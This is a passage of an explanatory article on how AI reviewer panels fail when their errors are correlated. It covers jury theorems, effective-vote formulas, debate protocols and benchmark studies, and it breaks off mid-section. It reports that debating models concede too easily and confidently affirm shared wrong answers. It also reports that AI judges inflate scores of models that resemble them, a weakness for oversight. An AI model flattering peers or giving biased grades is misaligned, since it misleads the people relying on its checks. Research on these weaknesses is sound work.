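# Correlated errors and false consensus among multiple AI reviewers

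## Why several AI reviewers are expected to be safer than one

People who use AI for serious work often ask several models to check the same diagnosis, contract or scientific paper, and they take agreement among the models as evidence that the result is right. The reasoning is the same as for a second medical opinion. One reviewer may make a mistake, but two or three are unlikely to make mistakes on the same items. Measurements show that AI models' mistakes do overlap a good deal, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

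A hospital has three AI models check a child's prescription in which a misplaced decimal point has made the dose ten times too high, and all three approve it. Suppose each model misses one in ten errors of this kind. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the models share a blind spot, so that when one misses an error the others nearly always do too, the probability is close to one in ten. Each model's own miss rate is the same in both cases. Even a small shared blind spot makes a large difference. Suppose none of the three can spot one wrong dose in a hundred, and they miss the rest independently, with each model's total miss rate still 10%. Then about 1.1% of wrong doses get past all three, eleven times the rate if all misses were independent.

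A fair guess is that a single model misses one error in ten. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 60 invented paediatric cases, half of them with one medication error each. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 27 of the 30 errors in English. Microsoft Copilot, another of the four, had moved to GPT-5 that month, so a hospital consulting both would have been relying largely on one model. Other chatbots did much worse on a different test. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tried five, some of them small or older versions, which caught between 45% and 79% of the errors in dosage and usage.

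Long before AI reviewers existed, pharmacists multiplied error rates to estimate the benefit of a second check. ISMP Canada's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column from a medication-safety institute, stated that people find about 95% of mistakes when checking a colleague's work. With a dispensing error rate of 5%, errors should then reach the patient in "5% of 5%" of cases, or 0.25%. The same column describes a second check that failed. A pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68. A second pharmacist redid the calculation and also got 0.068, but misread the 0.68 on the screen as the number he expected.

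ISMP Canada explained such failures by the source of the error. A colleague will rarely repeat an error that starts with one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, but may repeat one caused by the task itself, such as misreading a label or screen that shows decimal points badly, because both people read the same label or screen. Staff also give up independence without noticing. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from ISMP in the United States, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it, which tells the colleague what to find. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that observers found nurses carrying out more than 90% of required double checks, but only about 1% of them fully independently. It also reports that checks in which the first nurse primed the second did not significantly reduce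 errors.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A reviewer is an AI model that answers, grades or checks an item; some papers call it a judge. A panel is a group of reviewers whose verdicts on the same item count together. A vote combines verdicts that the reviewers gave separately, usually by majority. In a debate, the reviewers read each other's answers and may revise their own over one or more rounds. Reviewers make independent errors if, once you know the true answer, learning that one reviewer is wrong doesn't help you predict whether another is wrong. The definition assumes you know the true answer because two good reviewers agree most of the time simply by both being right, and that agreement is harmless.

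False consensus is agreement on a wrong answer, whether the reviewers agreed from the start or only after a debate. False assurance is a user's having more confidence in an agreement than it supports. The three models that approved the tenfold dose reached a false consensus. A pharmacist who dispenses it without checking it, because they treat the approvals as three separate checks when the models share a blind spot, has false assurance. This would be true even if the dose were correct.

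### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and, in its usual modern form, that the voters' errors are independent given the truth. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the original theorem also assumes that all voters are equally competent and that each picks exactly one of the two options. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tests this logic, notes that panels of AI judges draw on it.

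Suppose each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. With three reviewers, all are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two more reviewers changes the verdict only when the first three split two to one and both new reviewers side with the minority. This corrects a wrong verdict 6.1% of the time (0.096 × 0.64) and overturns a correct one 1.5% of the time (0.384 × 0.04). The net gain of 4.6 points brings the majority's accuracy to 94.2% with five reviewers, and it reaches 98.0% with nine.

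The first condition is as important as the second. Independent reviewers who are each right only 40% of the time do worse together than alone: a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of nine 27%. Few people would knowingly use such reviewers, but a reviewer with good average accuracy can still be right less than half the time on a particular kind of item. When several reviewers share that weakness, the two conditions conflict, because independence makes the majority less accurate than a single reviewer on those items.

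The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still err together, because they may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked under the same distractions. Sorting items by everything the voters have in common can restore independence in theory, but some of the resulting groups will consist of items on which those common influences mislead. Voters are more often wrong than right on these items, so restoring independence this way tends to undermine the assumption that voters are competent.

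A hypothetical panel illustrates the harm from correlated errors. Each reviewer judges 95% of straightforward items correctly, and these make up four-fifths of the total. Something about the remaining fifth misleads all the reviewers, so each judges only 20% of those items correctly. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore 80%, and the reviewers' errors are independent within each kind of item.

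| Reviewers | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, one item in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 80.4% |

The larger panel has lost almost all of its benefit. The majority of the nine reviewers is nearly always right on the easy items and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones. Adding more reviewers would only bring the majority's accuracy closer to 80%, the share of items on which the common influences favour the right answer. This fits the general result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances its members share are favourable.

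*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers the theorem from the position of a user who has the advisers' answers but no answer key. Three independent reviewers who are each right on 80% of items would be unanimous on 52% of items and unanimously wrong on only 0.8%. A unanimous verdict would then be right 98.5% of the time, so trusting it would be reasonable. But the user cannot tell from the verdicts whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong, so correlated errors can make wrong ones more common while the user still assumes the 98.5% rate.

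Independent panels also disagree more than one might expect. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers vote on each side in about 61%. A split is therefore not a sign that a panel is working badly. Sasahara and colleagues propose looking for a "dissent deficit", where a panel splits less often than independent reviewers of the same accuracy would. If easy questions or unequal skill do not explain the deficit, the panel's members are probably not voting independently.

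### Votes, chains and debates

Developers combine reviewers in three common ways, and independence is at risk in a different place in each.

The simplest approach is to collect separate answers. Model Council, a feature of the Researcher agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, runs a question through GPT and Claude models at the same time, keeps both reports whole, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. Users can then choose between the reports, or combine them, "with higher confidence". They treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right, as in majority voting, although no votes are counted. Neither model can influence the other's report, so any dependence between the reports comes from what the models already had in common or from sources they both retrieved.

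In a chain, one model checks what another has produced. In Critique, a second option in Microsoft's Researcher, GPT writes a report and Claude improves its structure, completeness and sourcing before the user sees it. Unlike a vote, a chain can repair a specific fault. Its weakness is that the checker starts from the draft it is supposed to doubt. A checker that worked out its own answer first would come closer to what medication-safety guidance means by an independent check, but the job would have to be done twice.

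The third arrangement is multi-round debate, which *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) describes formally. Every model first answers the question alone. In each later round, every model receives the question and all the answers from the previous round, then answers again. The process stops when the models agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

Du, Li and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They had three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. On arithmetic expressions, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of three 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Such tasks are easy for current models, but the gap between voting and debate is still instructive because the copies exchanged reasons as well as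 answers. In one example, a puzzle about gems in a treasure chest, one copy first answered 225 and another 595. After reading the second copy's working, the first corrected one of its two mistakes and arrived at 560. A round later it accepted 595, the right answer. Du and colleagues also found problems on which every copy began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, which is impossible with a majority vote.

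Du and colleagues found that debates usually converged on one answer, but it was sometimes wrong, and the models would then confidently affirm it and cite their agreement with each other as support. The models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, which suggests that some of the quick agreement came from models conceding too easily.

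### Cooperative and adversarial debate

In AI safety, "debate" often means a zero-sum contest between two AI systems, as proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports can now follow the one line of argument on which the choice depends.

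The case for debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, two strong debaters can lead a much weaker judge to the truth. Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this claim, in which a judge limited to quick checks can settle problems far harder than any it is known to be able to solve alone. Results in practice are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but groups of weaker AI judges did not improve significantly under any of the protocols, however many judges took part.

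In the adversarial game, a debater who drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii has conceded and should lose. In the cooperative procedure of Du and colleagues, however, participants are meant to revise their answers after reading the others, and they end with a shared answer. The kind of false consensus described above is therefore mainly a hazard of cooperative debate, where the participants' agreement serves as the evidence.

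False consensus can arise in two ways. The reviewers may share an error before anyone speaks. Separate votes will then not expose it, and a debate will start from it. Estornell and Liu proved, within their model of debate, that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more participants share the same misconception. The reviewers may also start out divided and spread the error through discussion. In the same model, when enough participants give similar answers, those answers outweigh both the minority's answers and the question itself.

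For the child's prescription, the first route would mean that all three models misread the decimal point from the start. The second would mean that one model flagged the dose, then withdrew its objection after seeing that the other two had approved it. The hospital receives three approvals either way, and could tell which had happened only from a record of the first-round answers.

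## What agreement is worth when errors are correlated

To measure how far two reviewers' mistakes coincide, you need a set of items with an answer key. For each reviewer, write 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. The error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. Statisticians call it the phi coefficient, φ, when the columns hold only zeros and ones. If the reviewers' error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

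φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The product e₁e₂ is the share of items that both would get wrong by chance, so φ is zero when errors are independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 wrong doses. By chance they would both miss about 10. If they miss the same 100, φ is 1. If they both miss 46, φ is (0.046 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.4. In that case, when one reviewer misses a wrong dose, the chance that the other misses it too is 46%, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

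Reviewers don't have to influence each other for φ to be high. In the previous section's hypothetical panel, where one item in five misled everyone, φ is 0.56 because one reviewer's mistake suggests that the item is misleading.

φ has two limitations. Reviewers with unequal error rates cannot reach 1: if one errs on 10% of items and the other on 30%, φ is at most 0.51, even when the first never errs alone. More importantly, φ counts two reviewers as both wrong whether or not they give the same wrong answer. This makes no difference when the only verdicts are "approve" and "reject". When many answers are possible, two mistaken reviewers may contradict each other, and the contradiction warns the user.

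### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes, calculated from φ, is the number of independent reviewers whose average would vary as much as the correlated panel's.

Let k reviewers have the same error rate e, so that each column of zeros and ones has variance v = e(1 − e). The covariance of any two columns is φv. The average of the k columns is the share of the panel that is wrong on an item, and its variance is

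(1/k²) × [kv + k(k − 1)φv] = (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average of n independent reviewers has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so interviewing ten people on one street yields less information than interviewing ten people chosen at random. If φ differs from pair to pair, the formula uses the average over all pairs.

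In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average φ among the nine models was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 here. A hundred models with the same average φ would be worth 2.5 votes.

| φ | Three reviewers | Nine reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
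| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, three reviewers already provide two-thirds of the independent evidence that an unlimited number could. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 helps a panel of three as much as adding six reviewers would.

### Why φ does not settle how often a panel is wrong

The figure of 2.18 effective votes is derived from the variance of an average, so it doesn't show that the panel's majority is about as reliable as two independent reviewers. Users want to know how often the majority is wrong and how often all the reviewers are wrong together, and neither can be calculated from the error rates and pairwise correlations alone.

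For three or more jurors, error rates and pairwise correlations do not generally determine the probability that all of them err. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) shows this by counting equations. Three jurors can be right or wrong in eight patterns, each with its own probability. Their three error rates, their three pairwise correlations and the rule that probabilities sum to one give only seven equations, so one probability, such as that of all three erring, remains undetermined. For nine jurors, there are 46 equations and 512 patterns.

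The free quantity matters a lot. The table below shows three possible panels of three reviewers choosing between two verdicts. In every panel, each reviewer errs on 10% of items and each pair has a φ of 0.4.

| All three wrong | Majority wrong | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.8% | 0% |
| 2.8% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| 4.6% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

In the first row, reviewers mostly err in pairs. The majority verdict is less accurate than a single reviewer, but a unanimous verdict is always right. In the last row, whenever two reviewers err, the third does too. This panel's majority verdict is the most accurate of the three, but its unanimous verdicts are the least reliable. All three panels have 1.7 effective votes and are unanimous on 83.8% of items, so a user without an answer key could not tell them apart by how often their reviewers agree.

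Kaniovski proved two theorems that give different results because they assume different patterns of dependence among jurors. If jurors who are right more often than not have no dependence beyond that between pairs, positive correlation makes the majority less accurate. If the pattern of votes is instead as close to independence, by least squares, as the correlation allows, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Each pattern is possible only for some values of accuracy and correlation, but where both are possible, the same correlation φ can reduce the majority's accuracy or leave it unchanged.

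Only measurement can show which pattern a particular panel follows, and sometimes voting adds little. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small language models on marking other models' solutions as correct or incorrect. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Majority votes by three judges drawn from the best five added 0.06 percentage points. Three independent judges, each 89% accurate, would have reached 96.6% by majority vote.

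### A model of shared difficulty and shared wrong answers

To calculate how often a whole panel errs together, we have to make an assumption about how errors arise. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, assumes that some questions are harder than others for every model, and that models that get a question wrong tend to give the same wrong answer.

For the first cause, each question has its own probability p that a model answers it correctly, and the models answer independently once p is fixed. The values of p follow a Beta distribution, which covers quantities between 0 and 1, and their mean a is the models' average accuracy. A second parameter, the concentration c, controls how much p varies between questions. When c is large, all questions are about equally hard. When c is small, nearly every model gets the same large set of questions right and the same few wrong.

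The models' errors are connected only through p, so the covariance of two models' errors is the variance of p, which for a Beta distribution is a(1 − a)/(c + 1). Dividing by a(1 − a) gives the correlation φ = 1/(c + 1), so c = 1/φ − 1.

For the second cause, a mistaken model gives the shared wrong answer with probability s. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer of its own. The probability that all M models agree on one wrong answer is then the probability that all of them err, multiplied by the probability that all of them land on the shared answer:

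s^M × (1 − a)c/c × ((1 − a)c + 1)/(c + 1) × … × ((1 − a)c + M − 1)/(c + M − 1)

Liu calls this the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors.

If three reviewers each err on 10% of items and φ = 0.4, then c is 1.5 and (1 − a)c is 0.15. The first reviewer errs with probability 0.15/1.5, or 10%. Given that error, the second errs with probability 1.15/2.5, or 46%, because an item that one reviewer gets wrong is more likely to be hard. After two errors, the third errs with probability 2.15/3.5, or 61%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 2.8% chance that all three err, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. This result, shown in the middle row of the table above, depends on the Beta distribution because φ alone does not determine how often all three err.

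If the only possible verdicts are "approve" and "reject", every mistaken reviewer gives the same answer, so s is 1 and the floor is 2.8%. If mistaken reviewers choose the shared answer only half the time, the floor falls to 0.35%, even though φ is the same. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence on a question with a thousand possible answers than on a yes-or-no question.

### Liu's tests on seven benchmarks

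Liu tested the formula on four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question separately, and the panel's answer was the most common one. Five of the seven benchmarks were sets of mathematics problems of varying difficulty: GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), counted separately. The other two were graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and ten-option general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro). Liu measured accuracy, correlation and the spread of wrong answers on each benchmark, then compared the formula's predictions with the panel's actual results.

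| Benchmark | Questions | Panel accuracy (predicted) | All four give the same wrong answer (predicted) | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 97.3% (97.5%) | 1.4% (1.0%) | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.6% (95.9%) | 0.4% (0.6%) | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 73.4% (75.9%) | 4.0% (2.2%) | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 70.0% (75.6%) | 0% (1.1%) | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3% (53.1%) | 0% (1.6%) | 0% |
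| GPQA | 198 | 36.9% (38.1%) | 3.0% (3.0%) | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 45.8% (46.1%) | 14.3% (15.5%) | 29.8% |

The predictions missed the panel's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and the floor by 0.9. The fit is good, but only after Liu replaced s with the measured shares of the most common wrong answers, which adds inputs to the formula. With a single shared wrong answer, the formula would have predicted a floor of 41.1% on MMLU-Pro, nearly three times the real one, because mistaken models there split among several of the ten options. The shares carry over between subjects. When Liu predicted each benchmark's accuracy using the average shares from the other six, the mean error was 2.4 points.

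The last column is the unanimous error rate, the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong. This is the figure a user of the panel needs, and it can be far higher than the floor. On GPQA, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 3% of questions, but they were unanimous on only 13%, so almost a quarter of their unanimous answers were wrong.

Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics. This holds for AIME and MATH-500, but the 4.0% on OlympiadBench is higher than the figure for GPQA. The AIME result also rests on few cases, since the panel was unanimous on only 16 of the 60 problems. A panel whose unanimous answers were wrong 17% of the time would still get all 16 right about once in twenty tries.

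Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel was marked wrong. In two, the answer was correct but the automatic marking had rejected its format. The other four were shared errors. In one, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation per mole where the answer key had it per gram. In another, they all miscounted a particle's revolutions in an accelerator in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. Without the two marking errors, the unanimous error rate on GPQA is 15%. Strict marking may have inflated other figures too, because the panel's accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro is far below what the models' developers report.

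### The strongest case for agreement

Liu compared ways to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. The usual method, taking the model's own most common answer, was right on 36.7% of the problems. Taking the solution that Qwen itself scored highest, on a scale from 0 to 10, was right on 30.0%. Liu also had the three other models solve each problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions, and chose the solution whose answer most of them had reached. This was right on 56.7% of the problems, or 17 instead of the 11 that Qwen's most common answer got right. No way of choosing among Qwen's solutions could have done better, because none of them was correct on the other 13 problems.

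Agreement with other models also raised accuracy when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions, from 63.3% to 83.3%, and when Qwen wrote them for OlympiadBench, from 65.4% to 72.6%. The panel matched or beat four reward models (networks trained specifically to score solutions) on all four benchmarks where Liu compared them, though its lead over the best one could have been due to chance.

To control for the possibility that the other models were simply better at mathematics than Qwen, Liu compared panels of different models with panels made by asking each of the same models several times, so that average accuracy was equal. Mixing models still added 12 to 17 percentage points on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

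A 20-point gain looks too large for the correlations to explain. The average φ was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula for effective votes, four answers from one model are worth 1.3 votes and four from different families 1.7. The gain is probably larger because φ does not measure whether wrong answers match. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that repeats its own mistake gives the same wrong number each time, but models that make different mistakes rarely give the same number, so two correct answers can win against two incorrect ones.

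Agreement was also informative for computer programs, which, like answers to mathematics problems, can be wrong in many different ways. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same test inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, they passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split.

These results strongly support treating agreement as evidence when the models work separately, there are many possible answers and no single misconception dominates. Even then, Liu notes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. On AIME 2024, dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its accuracy from 70% to 77%. Without an answer key, however, a user seldom knows which model is strongest.

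### How another approval can lower confidence

In Liu's model, each reviewer has some chance of getting even a very hard question right, so every additional reviewer who agrees makes a unanimous answer more trustworthy. But if some faults affect the whole panel at once, further agreement can make the answer less trustworthy. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary Roman pot. A laboratory test for a trace element identifies whether the pot's clay came from Britain or Italy, and it is wrong 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element to its clay, and tests on those pots are positive 90% of the time wherever the pots were made. The first few positive results raise the probability of a British origin, to about 95% after five. Further positives make it increasingly likely that the pot came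 from the workshop, so the probability of a British origin falls back towards 50%.

The same happens with witnesses at an identity parade. Gunn and colleagues assumed, from experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If one parade in a hundred is so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that a defendant was acquitted if all 23 judges found him guilty.

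The same argument applies to a hypothetical panel of AI reviewers checking prescriptions that are equally likely to be right or wrong. In 2% of cases, a common failure makes every reviewer approve. For example, the software that extracts the dose might silently replace an implausible number with the usual one. In the other 98%, each reviewer independently judges the prescription correctly 90% of the time. The probability that n reviewers all approve is therefore 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9ⁿ if the prescription is right and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ if it is wrong. The probability that a prescription they all approve is right is the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

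After one approval, the probability that the prescription is right is 88.4%. It peaks at 97.2% with three unanimous approvals, then falls to 95.2% with nine and 87.4% with twenty. It falls because at least one of nine working reviewers mistakenly rejects a correct prescription about 61% of the time, while a failed panel always approves unanimously. Nine approvals therefore raise the probability that the panel has failed from 2% to 9.5%, and in half of those cases the prescription is wrong.

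A single dissent can therefore be reassuring. Eight approvals and one rejection rule out a failure that makes every reviewer approve, and the probability that the prescription is right rises above 99.999%. That figure assumes that failed reviewers approve everything. If they still reject one prescription in twenty, the probability is 98.5% after an eight-to-one vote and 96.9% after a unanimous one, so the split vote is still more reassuring, but only slightly.

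How far confidence falls also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If each is right 99% of the time, nine approvals are expected, and confidence slips only from 98.0% to 97.9%. But a 2% chance of common failure still keeps confidence at or below about 98%, however many reviewers approve. Gunn and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography. Repeating a standard test for prime numbers should reduce the chance of accepting a composite number to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a random memory error can make the program accept every number, however many times it repeats the test. Over a month in ordinary memory, such an error is more than 2⁸⁰ times as likely as the test accepting a composite number by chance.

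The first column of the table uses Sasahara and colleagues' formula for independent advisers. The second uses the Beta distribution with φ = 0.4, and the third adds the 2% common failure to otherwise independent reviewers. In all three, a working reviewer is right 90% of the time and the prior odds are even.

| Unanimous approvals | Independent errors | Shared difficulty | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
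| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| 9 | over 99.999% | 99.0% | 95.2% |

With three reviewers, the last two columns are almost the same, so only larger panels would show which set of assumptions is closer to the truth. Gunn and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a failure makes each test much weaker but not useless. Confidence falls as failure becomes the more likely explanation, then rises again once enough weak evidence accumulates.

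A common failure can be a lasting tendency that all the models share, rather than a rare or sudden event. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) studied AI judges that predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows customers two versions of something to see which does better. It found that judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results, and that larger panels were no better at predicting those results.

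Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found an even stronger inclination in daily advice on 24 large stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In calm markets, when all three models gave a verdict on the same stock, all three verdicts were "buy" 97.0% of the time. The correlation of their errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent advisers of the same accuracy. Models that nearly always give a "buy" verdict are bound to be right and wrong together, because any fall in price makes all of them wrong. In calm markets, a unanimous "buy" was right only 8.6 percentage points more often than the base rate at which the stocks rose.

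## How much the errors of different models overlap

Some leaderboards that rank AI models publish every model's answer to every question, so researchers can compare the mistakes of hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two of these leaderboards. The one run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both had picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

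When two models both got a Helm question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Random picking is a weak baseline, because multiple-choice tests include some wrong options designed to be tempting, and those would attract unconnected models too. Still, φ does not measure how often two wrong models give the same answer, which a user sees as agreement.

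Some of the matches have an obvious source. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently derived from the other, matched on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 matched on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Across all pairs, having the same developer raised the match rate by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. For two models from different companies, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts a match rate of 60% if both are of average accuracy and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. The natural way to assemble a panel is to choose the best model from each of several companies. Such models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong on a question, they are more likely to give the same answer.

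Overlapping errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer in place of the answer key, so other models scored a point whenever they agreed with it. These judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a judge model gets 80 right and marks other models' answers against its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80, so both are wrong on 20 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of the 20, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. If its mistakes were independent of the judge's, the two would both be right on 48 questions and both wrong on only 8, and at the same match rate the weaker model would score about 53, so the inflation comes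 from the overlap. At that match rate, a stronger model that gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80, scores only 86, because the judge marks it wrong on the ten questions where only the stronger model is right.

Kim and colleagues used their third dataset, 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions, to simulate 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have suited the job badly, and 20 careful recruiters would have rejected them too, so the 20% doesn't measure how many were wrongly rejected. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has a much smaller chance of being judged fairly elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

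### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity measure that discounts the agreement two models would reach through accuracy alone, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If they put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the correct option, and each question has m options, chance agreement is

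p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

The first term is agreement on the right answer, and the second is agreement on a wrong one, assuming that mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is zero for independent models and 1 for models that always agree with complete certainty.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, are certain of every answer, and are both wrong on 12% of questions. Then φ is 0.5, whichever wrong options they choose. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. Both models are right on 72% of questions, so if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, observed agreement is 0.84 and CAPA is 0.54. If they match on half of their shared mistakes, CAPA is 0.37, and if they never match, it is 0.19. CAPA therefore depends both on whether models fail on the same questions, which φ measures, and on whether they then give the same wrong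 answer, which Kim and colleagues' match rate measures.

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Similarity was measured separately, by applying CAPA to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since better models should score higher and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%. Researchers already knew that models favour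 their own answers, and a common precaution is to use a judge from another company, but this is not enough if that company's model makes the same mistakes.

In training, by contrast, differences between models were useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more when the weaker one was less like it. Their explanation is that a dissimilar model, even a weaker one, has learned some things that the stronger model has not. They also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

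### Nine judges and 1,000 items

The overlap in errors between pairs of models does not determine how often a whole panel fails. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports direct counts of those failures for its panel, the one worth 2.18 effective votes. Its author, Guneet Kohli, gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "a man is asleep on a train" contradicts "the man is awake" but neither implies nor contradicts "the man is going home". Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people. Kohli treated the majority label as correct, and each model disagreed with it on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

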